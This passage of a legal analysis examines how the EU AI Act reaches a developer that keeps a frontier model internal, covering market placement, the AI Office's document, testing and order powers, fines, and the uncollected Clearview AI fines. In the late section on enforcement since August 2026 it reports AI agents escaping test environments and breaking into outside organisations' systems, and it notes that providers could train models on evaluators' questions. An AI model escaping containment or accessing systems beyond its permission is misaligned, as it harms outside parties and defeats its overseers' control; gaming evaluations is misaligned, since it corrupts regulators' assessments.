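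The researchers might also train the model further. Their university would normally become the provider of the modified model only if that training used more than 10^26 operations, which no university is likely to use on one project. If they did the extra training through the developer's servers, the developer might count as the one modifying the model. The Commission considers control over the model's weights (its learned parameters) an important factor in deciding this.

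### A contractor that only tests the model

A developer gives a security firm in Berlin access to its model for six weeks to look for ways to make it misbehave. The firm is an outside company, but it is using the model to sell the developer a service, not for its own purposes.

There is a strong argument that giving a model to contractors in the Union for testing doesn't place it on the market. The Blue Guide doesn't treat a product as placed on the market when a manufacturer transfers a pre-production unit for testing. It also ties supply to end use in the Union, and a tester isn't an end user in the ordinary sense. The exclusion in Article 2(8) should also cover the work, unless it counts as real-world testing. These conclusions are inferences, because the Commission's guidelines give no example involving AI contractors.

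If the firm also modifies the model as part of its work, it probably doesn't become a provider, because the Commission treats development on a provider's behalf as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The contract could change the answer. If the firm may also use the model to write reports for its other clients, or accepts free access as payment, it has become a customer. A contractor in Berlin who uses the coding assistant to write the developer's software isn't testing it either, so the assistant is in service for ordinary work in the Union, much as it is with the Paris engineers.

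### A model trained by several partners

Suppose the developer trains a second model with a French telecoms company and an Italian research institute, and the consortium places it on the market. The Commission says that the coordinator is usually the provider, although the consortium itself might be, and that each case must be assessed individually. Its FAQ adds that whoever trains a model may not be in charge of its development contractually, economically or technically. The question is who has authority over the training, and contracts are part of the evidence.

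The guidelines don't address whether sharing the finished model among the members is itself placement. The answer may depend on who the provider is. If the consortium is the provider, the members are using a model they made together, which is closer to own use than to supply. If the developer is the provider, as coordinator, it is giving a finished model to a separate French company for use in that company's business, which looks like ordinary supply on the Union market.

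The consortium agreement could therefore be decisive. Joint ownership from the start of training would support treating the members' use as own use, whereas a licence from the coordinator to the other members would look like supply. This is also an inference, and a court could consider who actually controlled the project, whatever the agreement says.

A customer in the Union, such as a bank in Frankfurt, might pay the developer to train a model on its behalf. Under the guidelines, the customer is the provider if it then places the model on the market, which fits the definition in Article 3(3).

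But the guidelines don't cover a bank that uses the model only internally. On a literal reading of Article 3(10), the developer has made the model available on the market, because it supplied the model to a European user for money. The developer could reply that it isn't a provider, because the definition requires offering the model under its own name and it never did so. If that argument succeeded, and the bank's internal use didn't count as placing the model on the market either, a systemic-risk model could be in use in Frankfurt with no provider. The Commission would have good reason to resist that result, probably by treating the developer as the provider.

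### European cloud sites and investors

The developer might rent a data centre in Finland to train its model. The operator would store the model's parameters but would have no right to use them. The developer would be the operator's customer and would supply the model to nobody. The Commission's example of placing a model on the market through a cloud computing service seems to concern models offered to users through the cloud. The Commission also treats a developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository, rather than the company hosting it, as the provider. Training in Finland is therefore very unlikely to count as placing the model on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts development work anyway.

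The position is less clear if the Finnish servers then run the coding assistant for staff in California. The system physically operates in the Union, so a regulator could call this "own use in the Union". The Blue Guide's reference to first use "by the end user" suggests that the staff's location, California, matters more. This is probably the better reading, but it will become less natural as AI agents work with less supervision. If thousands of agents in Finland ran experiments for weeks under a few supervisors in California, it would be strange to say that all the use took place in California.

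A European investor matters least, because buying shares in a developer doesn't involve receiving its model, and the Act's scope under Article 2 doesn't depend on who owns the company. A supervised demonstration in Paris shouldn't bring the developer under the Act either, because the Blue Guide doesn't treat a product demonstration under controlled conditions as placing the product on the market.

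An investment can bring a developer under the Act if it comes with access to the model. If a German carmaker invests €200 million and its engineers get early use of the model, the developer has supplied the model in the course of business and is its provider. The same would apply if a Finnish cloud operator accepted use of the model as part of its payment.

### The contacts compared

The table covers developers that have not already placed the model on the market in some other way. Answers marked "Inference" come from applying the Act's definitions where the Commission has given no direct example.

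| Contact with Europe | Does the developer supply the model? | Commercial activity? | Use on the Union market? | Provider, if placed | Is the model placed on the market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten engineers in Paris use the coding assistant | Only if a company can supply itself | Yes, if a business context is enough | Disputed | Developer | Open: depends on recital 97 |
| Paris team receives only the assistant's output | No | Yes, if a business context is enough | No | None | Probably not (inference) |
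| Recruiters in California rank applicants in Lyon | Only if a company can supply itself | Yes, if a business context is enough | Disputed, but it affects rights in the Union | Developer | Yes under the guidelines, on a disputed legal basis |
| German hospital gets a free pilot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developer | Almost certainly |
| University researchers get accounts | Yes | Depends on the project | Yes | Developer | Uncertain (inference) |
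| Contractor only tests the model | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Developer | Probably not (inference) |
| Consortium shares a model among its members | Depends on the agreement | Usually | Yes, for members in the Union | Usually the coordinator | Uncertain (inference) |
| German bank commissions a model for its own use | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes | Probably the developer | Uncertain (inference) |
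| Developer trains at a Finnish cloud site | No | Yes | No | None | Very unlikely (inference) |
| European investor buys shares only | No | Yes | No | None | No (inference) |
| European investor also gets early access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developer | Almost certainly (inference) |

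## The AI Office's powers to demand documents, test models and order measures

Most of the answers in that comparison depend on facts that only the developer knows, such as who uses the model, where they are and what they do with it. The AI Act gives the European Commission powers to obtain those facts. Article 88 makes the Commission the only authority that can enforce the model duties in Chapter V, and the AI Office carries out that enforcement. A national authority can ask the Commission to use these powers but can't use them itself.

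According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, three of the powers escalate, starting with requests for documents. The table shows these powers and the steps around them. The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left Articles 88 to 94 unchanged.

| Step | Trigger | Addressee | Consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
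| Monitoring (Article 89) | None needed, though companies that build on a model can complain | Providers | None at this stage |
| Expert alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel suspects a concrete risk at Union level, or a model that meets the Article 51 criteria | The AI Office | Nothing to refuse |
| Request for documents or information (Article 91) | The Commission needs them to assess compliance, or the panel needs them for its work | The model's provider | Possible fine |
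| Structured dialogue (Articles 91 to 93) | The AI Office's choice | The model's provider | No fine, but a formal request may follow |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Documents were insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks | The model's provider | Possible fine |
| Measures (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce systemic risk also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern | Providers | Possible fine |
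| Interim measures (2026 implementing regulation) | Urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent infringement | The model's provider | Unclear, because the regulation sets no separate penalty |

### Monitoring and alerts

Article 89 allows the AI Office to monitor whether providers comply with the Act and keep to the Code of Practice. It also allows companies that build products on a model to complain about its provider. Nobody builds products on an unreleased model, so the AI Office has to learn about such a model in another way.

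An employee is probably the most likely source of information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, mentions in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a general complaint tool.

The scientific panel is a more formal source. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to it, and a simple majority of members must vote for an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). That is 31 experts if all 60 seats are filled.

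Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. Neither ground mentions the market. The hypothetical developer's model would seem to meet the second.

The panel's alert must give the contact point of the model's provider. The panel could presumably give the company's American address, so this requirement isn't much of an obstacle, but it suggests that the drafters had a known provider in mind. After an alert, the Commission may use its other powers to assess the matter, but the alert doesn't extend those powers to companies they wouldn't otherwise cover.

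### Requests for documents and information

Article 91, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents the provider had to draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information needed to assess whether it complies with the Act. The Commission can also ask for information that the scientific panel needs.

In its request, the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

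A developer that believes it has no duties has probably not drawn up any of the documents, so the Commission would rely on its power to ask for additional information. It would want to know how much computation the training took, who has access to the model and whether any of them are in the Union.

### Dialogue and evaluation

Before making a formal request, the AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the Office is considering an evaluation, the dialogue covers the company's internal testing and its safeguards against systemic risks, both of which matter just as much for an unreleased model.

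The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue isn't enough. A company that has never dealt with the AI Office has no existing dialogue and might not want to start one.

If the AI Office wants to test a model itself, it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation:

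- Article 92(1)(a): to assess compliance, when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- Article 92(1)(b): to investigate systemic risks at Union level from systemic-risk models, particularly after an alert from the panel.

The AI Office therefore doesn't always have to follow the escalating sequence. Ground (b) doesn't require it to ask for documents first or to suspect a breach.

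### What access to a model can include

Article 92 mentions access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out how far this can go. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can ask for:

- the model's weights and source code;
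- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with the model;
- internal access, including every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

This is much more access than a customer gets. An engineer at the company may be able to run a version of the model without safety filters or inspect its internal computations, and the AI Office's testers could ask to do the same. The list isn't exhaustive, so they could ask for more access than any employee has.

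The Commission must issue a formal decision specifying the access it wants, the conditions and the deadline. It may set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so that a provider cannot grant access but make the model too slow to test. The provider must also remove any other constraint that would materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off logging that would record the testers' activity, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. Otherwise the provider could see which questions the testers asked and train the model to do well on them. But logs also help detect intruders, so a provider might reasonably object to turning them off on the servers that hold its weights.

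The Commission can have outside experts carry out the tests. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. In assessing their independence, it must consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. But a strict approach could leave few candidates, because many of the people best able to test these models work with the companies that build them.

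The experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols. The provider can object to an expert's appointment but cannot veto it.

These rules give the Commission very deep access to a model once it is entitled to test it. The duty to provide that access remains with the model's provider, and an implementing regulation can't widen the Act it implements.

### Orders and urgent measures

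The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measures. The Commission can request that providers:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documents, copyright, the training summary and the representative in the Union;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict the supply of a model on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

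Article 93 is oddly drafted. Its first measure leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores those duties, but it apparently has to test the provider's model before ordering it to reduce the risk. By contrast, a recall only has to meet the general condition that a measure be necessary and appropriate.

A recall has no effect on a model that has never left the developer's servers. An order to reduce risks could matter much more, for example by requiring better protection of the weights or closer supervision of AI agents with access to the company's code. It's less clear whether the Commission could order a company to stop training a model or using it internally. The Act doesn't define mitigation measures, so a pause might count as one, but the restrictions that Article 93 expressly lists all concern the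 model's availability on the market.

A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and end the matter.

The implementing regulation also lets the European Commission order interim measures against a provider before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that an infringement appears to exist at first sight. The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

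The power to forbid a launch would be strong against a company about to release a dangerous model, but a company with no launch planned would lose nothing if the Commission used it. Such a company could also challenge the power itself. The regulation rests on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which authorise detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A court might decide that a power to block a product goes beyond such procedural rules.

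### Can the Commission make a company reveal whether it is a provider?

Articles 91 to 93 apply to providers, and a company becomes a model's provider only by placing that model on the market. If the AI Office asked the invented developer whether anyone in the Union uses its model, the developer could reply that it isn't a provider and doesn't have to say. But the Commission would need that information to know whether the developer is a provider and can be required to answer.

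The Commission has a decent case for demanding an answer. If it could not, a company that had secretly sold its model to a bank in Frankfurt could block the investigation by denying the sale. EU courts often interpret powers in a way that makes them effective. Article 54 also uses "provider" loosely, to include companies that haven't yet placed a model on the market. The power to keep a model off the market makes most sense if some providers have not yet released their models.

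The developer has the better textual argument. Article 91 concerns the compliance "of the provider", which assumes the company is a provider, and Article 2(1)(a) limits the whole Act to companies with some link to the Union.

A court could take a middle position and let the Commission demand answers when it already has some evidence that the company placed a model on the market. An invoice from the Munich hospital would be enough, and a detailed report from a whistleblower might be too. The request has to state its legal basis, so the Commission would have to explain why it considered the company a provider. If the Commission later fined the company for refusing, the company could dispute in court that it was a provider.

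No court has ruled on the point, so this is an inference, but it seems the most sensible solution. It makes the powers usable without extending them to every developer in the world, and it would put most of the risk on the right companies. A developer with no European users could refuse fairly safely, but one that had supplied the hospital would be relying on nobody being able to prove it.

The hospital isn't the model's provider, so the Commission can't use Article 91 to compel it to answer and may have to get the evidence from someone else. Because national authorities supervise most deployers of AI systems, a German authority might learn about the model while checking the hospital's own system.

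### Does a systemic risk remove the need for a provider?

Article 92(1)(b) allows an evaluation "to investigate systemic risks at Union level", without mentioning compliance or the market. The AI Office could therefore argue that it can examine a dangerous model regardless of its owner's legal status.

But Article 92(5) requires only "the providers of the general-purpose AI model concerned" to give access. Ground (b) gives the AI Office another reason to test a model, but no one else to demand access from. It also covers only systemic-risk models, so the definitions that make it hard to designate an unreleased model also make it hard to use ground (b) to test one.

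Ground (b) is therefore unlikely to reach a company with nothing on the market. It would be most useful to the AI Office against an existing provider that appears to follow every rule but whose model worries the scientific panel.

Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This is plausible when the company plans a European launch, because the duties to manage risk already apply during development. But Article 92 does not give the Commission this power over every unreleased model.

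### Separate powers over AI systems

The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office another set of powers that don't depend on a model being on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider, or providers in the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system. The exceptions include systems used in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, these powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

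These powers matter for the ten engineers in Paris. When they start using the coding assistant, the company puts a system into service in the Union and becomes that system's provider, even if it never becomes the model's provider. The new Article 75a would then let the AI Office:

- demand documents and information;
- order the company to give access to the system and explain it;
- order the company to keep data and documents;
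- enter the company's premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms.

Articles 91 to 93 contain no power to enter a company's offices, so the AI Office has stronger tools for investigating a coding assistant than for investigating the systemic-risk model inside it. Its powers over AI systems also apply to more parties. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* page includes the Act's definition of an "operator", which covers deployers as well as providers. But the AI Office can question a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the same corporate group as the provider.

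The AI Office can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. A company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. It must comply with a formal decision but can challenge it at the Court of Justice. Refusing an inspection can lead to fines and daily penalties, and national police can help the inspectors get in. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection isn't arbitrary or excessive but can't review whether it is necessary.

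This partly resolves the circularity. Article 75a restricts the use of the information to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the AI Act's purposes include enforcing the model duties. If inspectors in Paris found a contract with a German customer, the AI Office could probably use it to show that the company had placed the model on the market.

But the powers exist to enforce the rules for AI systems, and few of those rules apply to an ordinary coding assistant. If the AI Office inspected the Paris office mainly to learn about the model, the company could argue that the AI Office was misusing its powers. Recital 33 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) offers some support by analogy, because it forbids the AI Office to avoid the limits on one of its specified powers over systems by relying on a related general power.

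The right of entry also covers only premises in the Union. The AI Office could order the company to produce records kept in California, but its inspectors couldn't go there and take them.

Another difficulty is that Article 75 requires "the same provider" to have developed both the model and the system. The developer could argue that it is the provider only of the system, or that the research exclusion in Article 3(63) still covers its model. If it won, the AI Office would lose exclusive control of the case, but a French authority could then supervise the assistant.

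These powers don't help the AI Office if the company has no system in service in the Union. When the Paris team only receives code from California, the company is more clearly a deployer than a provider, so France would probably supervise it. If the company has no contact with Europe at all, the AI Office can't use either set of powers.

### A company that sells one model and keeps a stronger one

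By contrast, suppose a company already offers one model to the public in Europe and lets only its staff in California use a stronger one. If both come from the same pre-training run, the Commission regards them as one model, and all the powers described above apply to it. The dispute arises when the stronger model comes from a new run.

The company can't claim to be outside the Act, because it is the provider of the public model. Article 91 allows questions needed to assess "compliance of the provider with this Regulation", which isn't limited to one model. The AI Office could reasonably ask whether the company has trained another systemic-risk model, where it is in use and whether the company plans to release it. The answers would show whether the company should have notified the Commission. The company could object that the second model isn't the "model concerned", but that objection is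 weaker than saying it isn't a provider at all.

Any connection between the two models would strengthen the AI Office's case for requesting information about the stronger one. If the stronger model generated training data for the public model, tested it or now monitors its users, the AI Office can hardly assess the public model's risks without knowing something about the stronger one.

The Code of Practice may also reveal some of this information. Its safety chapter asks signatories to report on how they developed a model and how they use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A report on the public model could therefore reveal that it helped to build the stronger one. The report should also mention any significant contribution the stronger model made to the public model's development. But the Code requires these reports for models that companies place on the market,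 so it doesn't clearly require a separate report on a model that stays internal. It also binds only the companies that signed it.

The European Commission also writes that providers must notify it "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models", which would include the stronger model. But this is a short explanation on a help page, so it is weak evidence that Article 52 also covers models with no planned European release.

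The AI Office would find it harder to justify testing the stronger model than asking about it. The access rules cover the elements of "the general-purpose AI model concerned". Employee-level access to the public model might include tools that run on the stronger one, but not necessarily the stronger model's weights. To demand those, the AI Office would probably have to show either that the stronger model was itself on the market, perhaps through internal use in the Union, or that it was part of the public model's safeguards. An order to reduce the stronger model's risks would be even harder to justify, because Article 93 requires an evaluation first.

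### Use of the powers since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. They went to more than 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, Mätzler writes. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the requests to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) but didn't name the companies, so we can't tell from her account whether they included any developer without a European product.

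The AI Office titled each letter "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. Article 91 has no such category and requires providers to supply what the Commission asks for, so the title alone doesn't make an answer optional.

Incidents during the companies' own testing provided a more direct test. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google later disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

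On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The legal position depends on that information. If a company had already placed the model on the market, the AI Office's powers clearly apply. If the model was an early version of one due for European release, the Commission can rely on the duties that start during training. If the company never meant to release it, the case depends on the same disputed questions as the second model in the example above.

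In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen said that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches these incidents.

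Their dispute exposes a weakness in the Act's design. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act tacitly assumes regulators can define the limits of an AI model or system when a company deploys it. An agent that breaks out of a test doesn't fit that assumption, because it can harm outsiders before anyone has deployed it. The AI Office seems to be watching work inside the laboratories. At a meeting of the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November, it presented a review of technological developments that included incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

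*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the AI Office could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The reports so far describe requests for information and possible proceedings, but no compulsory model testing or order under Article 93. Both companies sell models in Europe, so a case against them could clarify how far the Act covers models in internal testing but leave open whether the Commission can question a company that sells nothing there.

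## Fines and enforcement against a company with no European sales

Suppose a court decides that the invented developer placed its model on the market when ten engineers in Paris started using its coding assistant, and that the company has ignored every duty that followed. The Commission can then fine it. But the maximum fine is small compared with what such companies raise from investors, and the Commission may never collect it from a company with almost no assets in Europe.

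### The maximum fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the limit. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must find that the provider, intentionally or negligently, did at least one of these things:

- broke a relevant provision of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
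- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The invented developer has no turnover, so it could be fined at most €15 million. The limit becomes 3% of turnover only for companies with a turnover above €500 million, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and one with €20 billion up to €600 million.

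If Safe Superintelligence still has no revenue, its maximum fine is also €15 million. That is roughly $17 million, or 0.2% of the about $8 billion it has raised. At 4% interest, $8 billion earns that much in under three weeks. Turnover is a poor measure of what a company with no sales can afford. A fine of 3% of Safe Superintelligence's April 2025 valuation would be $960 million.

Article 101 doesn't specify whether the €15 million limit applies to each infringement or to all of them together. If each of the four grounds supported a separate fine, the hypothetical developer could owe up to €60 million. The article also doesn't specify whether a provider's turnover includes its parent company's, which would matter if a large group kept its best model in a subsidiary with no sales.

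Daily penalties would worry a rich company more than a single fine, but the AI Act is unclear about whether the Commission can impose them. Article 101 lists factors for setting "the fine or periodic penalty payment", yet fines are the only penalty it expressly allows the Commission to impose. The July 2026 implementing regulation has the same problem, because it sets time limits for both fines and periodic penalty payments. A court would probably want a clearer legal basis before upholding daily penalties.

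The Commission might also struggle to justify the full €15 million. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of any commitments the provider has made. The developer could point out that the model had ten users in Europe and no customers, and that the Commission's own statements on internal use have differed. The Commission could reply that gravity depends on how dangerous the model is, however few people use it. The developer would take some risk by appealing, because the Court of Justice can increase a fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

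### The procedure and its time limits

In the implementing regulation, the European Commission sets out how a case proceeds:

1. The Commission opens proceedings. It can already have requested information or tested the model by then.
2. It sends the provider its preliminary findings.
3. The provider can ask for the file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, without other companies' business secrets. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see the rest, and they can't share it with the provider.
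4. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in an official EU language and in no more than 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes.
5. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, the provider misled it or the model's systemic risks changed significantly.

The Commission doesn't have to consider a late reply, so a company gains little by ignoring the Commission's letters. But the regulation is written for companies that exchange documents with the Commission electronically, and it has no rule for delivering findings to a company that refuses to acknowledge them.

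The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting on the day of the infringement or, if the infringement continues, on the day it stops. Each request for information, request for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five years. Even with restarts, the Commission must impose the fine within ten years, extended only by the time a case spends before the Court of Justice.

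If the developer's infringement stopped on 31 December 2027, for instance, the Commission would have until the end of 2032. A request for information on 1 June 2030 would extend that to 1 June 2035, and further requests could extend it to the end of 2037. Some infringements may last much longer than the conduct that caused them. A company that should have published a training summary arguably keeps breaking the rule until it publishes one.

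A delay could also raise the maximum fine. Article 101 refers to turnover in "the preceding financial year" without specifying what that year precedes. If it means the year before the decision, a developer that had no revenue in 2027 but €2 billion in 2030 could be fined up to €60 million in 2031 for what it did in 2027.

Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. Each attempt to enforce payment, whether by the Commission or by a member state at its request, also restarts this period, and here the regulation sets no outer limit. The Commission could therefore keep an unpaid fine enforceable indefinitely by trying to collect it at least once every five years. A company that ignores a fine now and plans to enter Europe in the 2030s may still have to pay it then.

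### Collecting a fine in Europe and in the United States

Collecting a fine within the Union is fairly simple. Under Article 299 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, a Commission decision ordering a company to pay is enforceable. A national authority checks only that the decision is authentic, and the Commission can then use that country's ordinary civil procedure, for example to seize a bank account. Only the Court of Justice can suspend enforcement. National courts can hear complaints about irregular enforcement, but they can't reconsider the fine.

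In the United States, the Commission would run into the revenue rule. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says countries generally recognise each other's judgments but don't enforce each other's taxes, fines or penalties. The test is whether a law compensates people or punishes wrongdoing. The IAPP classes GDPR fines as penal and notes that they are supposed to be proportionate, effective and dissuasive. Article 101(3) of the AI Act uses the same three adjectives, so a fine under it would almost certainly count as penal too.

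The Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute, includes the rule against recognising foreign fines in its overview of current US law. According to the law firm Wyrick's summary of its analysis, however, a private claimant who wins compensation in a European court might be able to enforce the judgment in the United States, even against a company with no European establishment. The Commission couldn't use this route to collect an AI Act fine, because the fine doesn't compensate anyone for a loss.

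An American court would probably refuse to enforce a fine even if the Commission had won an appeal and so had a court judgment as well as its own decision. A report for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, treats foreign judgments and foreign administrative acts as separate questions, but a judgment upholding a fine still enforces a penalty.

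The outcome therefore depends mostly on what the company owns in the Union.

The hypothetical developer's Paris office has perhaps a payroll account, a rental deposit and some laptops, which would cover only a small part of a €15 million fine. If the developer employs the engineers directly, it owns these assets and the Commission can pursue them. If it uses a French subsidiary, they belong to a separate company that doesn't owe the fine, although the Commission could still pursue the parent's shares in the subsidiary and any money the subsidiary owes the parent. A developer might do without a subsidiary to weaken the case that it supplied its model to someone else, but this makes its European property slightly easier to reach.

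Computing hardware in Europe could matter much more for collecting the fine if the developer owned it. A training cluster in Finland, for example, would probably be worth far more than the fine, but rented servers there would belong to their operator. If the developer had European customers, a court could also order one of them, such as a bank in Frankfurt, to pay the Commission what it owed the developer.

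A representative in the Union wouldn't help the Commission much in collecting a fine. Under Article 3(5), in AGORA's copy of the Act, a representative performs a provider's obligations under a written mandate. The Commission could deliver documents to the representative, but Article 101 allows fines only on the provider, so the Commission probably couldn't seize the representative's own property to collect one.

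### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

European regulators have repeatedly fined Clearview AI, a New York company with no presence in Europe, under the GDPR, which can apply to a company that sells nothing in the Union. Clearview collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of its database to police forces and government agencies. Its chief legal officer replied that the company had no place of business or customers in the Union and did nothing to bring itself under the GDPR, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italy's IrpiMedia.

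| Regulator | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | In April 2025 the regulator was still trying to notify the company officially |
| Greece, July 2022 | €20 million | The Greek consulate in New York failed to deliver the decision |
| France, 2022 | €20 million | Clearview ignored the accompanying order |
| France, May 2023 | €5.2 million | A further penalty for ignoring that order |
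| Netherlands, September 2024 | €30.5 million | Clearview didn't object, so it can no longer appeal |
| United Kingdom, May 2022 | £7.5 million | Clearview appealed, and the case is still in the courts |

EU countries have fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million. Solomon found that the company had paid nothing by April 2025. More than a year later, Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, put the total at €107 million, including the British fine, and still described Europe as regulating without collecting. Clearview also still lacked the EU representative that the GDPR requires.

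In Greece, the national revenue authority would normally collect the fine, but the data protection regulator told Solomon that the process couldn't even start because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. The revenue authority said the problem was a lack of agreements with other countries to enforce such fines. A Greek official said the regulator had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company and never expected to receive the money. In Italy, state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm.

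The regulators' orders to delete data have also had little effect. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, said the company couldn't delete French residents' data because a public photo doesn't show who is French.

Regulators have had more success against companies with a real presence in the Union than against those without one. Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026) reported in September that the Irish regulator had fined Google €403 million. Google has offices, subsidiaries and paying customers across Europe, so it can't simply ignore the decision.

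Clearview is close to the invented developer in the ways that matter for collecting a fine, but its fines come from separate national regulators working under different national laws. Against the invented developer, the Commission would have one decision enforceable in every member state. This would make it easier to reach property anywhere in the Union, but wouldn't help if the developer had none there.

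The companies' finances also differ. CPO Magazine cites estimates that put Clearview's annual revenue at $1 million to $5 million, so each €20 million fine was at least four times its yearly revenue, and Clearview may have been unable to pay. A developer with billions from investors could easily pay €15 million, and might do so to stay on good terms with a regulator it expects to need later. But paying could look like an admission that the Act applies, and the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks could cost the developer far more than the fine.

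The British case is the only one Clearview has fought. In 2023 a tribunal found that the UK regulator had no jurisdiction to fine the company. A higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The court had published no judgment by early December. The judges must interpret both the British and the EU versions of the GDPR, so regulators elsewhere may look to the ruling, although it won't bind EU courts.

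Clearview argued at the hearing that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). This is surprising, because the company has ignored similar orders from the EU. Clearview may want a ruling it can use against other regulators, or it may think British orders are harder to ignore. If the ICO wins, it will have established its power to fine Clearview but will still have to collect the money.

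### Pursuing directors and customers

Because the fines didn't work, some authorities and campaigners have turned to the people who run Clearview. The Dutch regulator confirmed to Solomon that it was investigating whether the directors are personally liable. It has also urged Dutch lawmakers to consider criminal penalties and warned Dutch organisations that they risk large fines if they use Clearview.

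In October 2025 the Austrian digital rights group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states make some violations criminal, and Austria has done so. In a criminal case, prosecutors can act against individuals and use EU-wide procedures. noyb says executives could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) presents the complaint as a test of whether criminal law can work where administrative fines have had little success. There is no sign so far that either approach has made Clearview pay.

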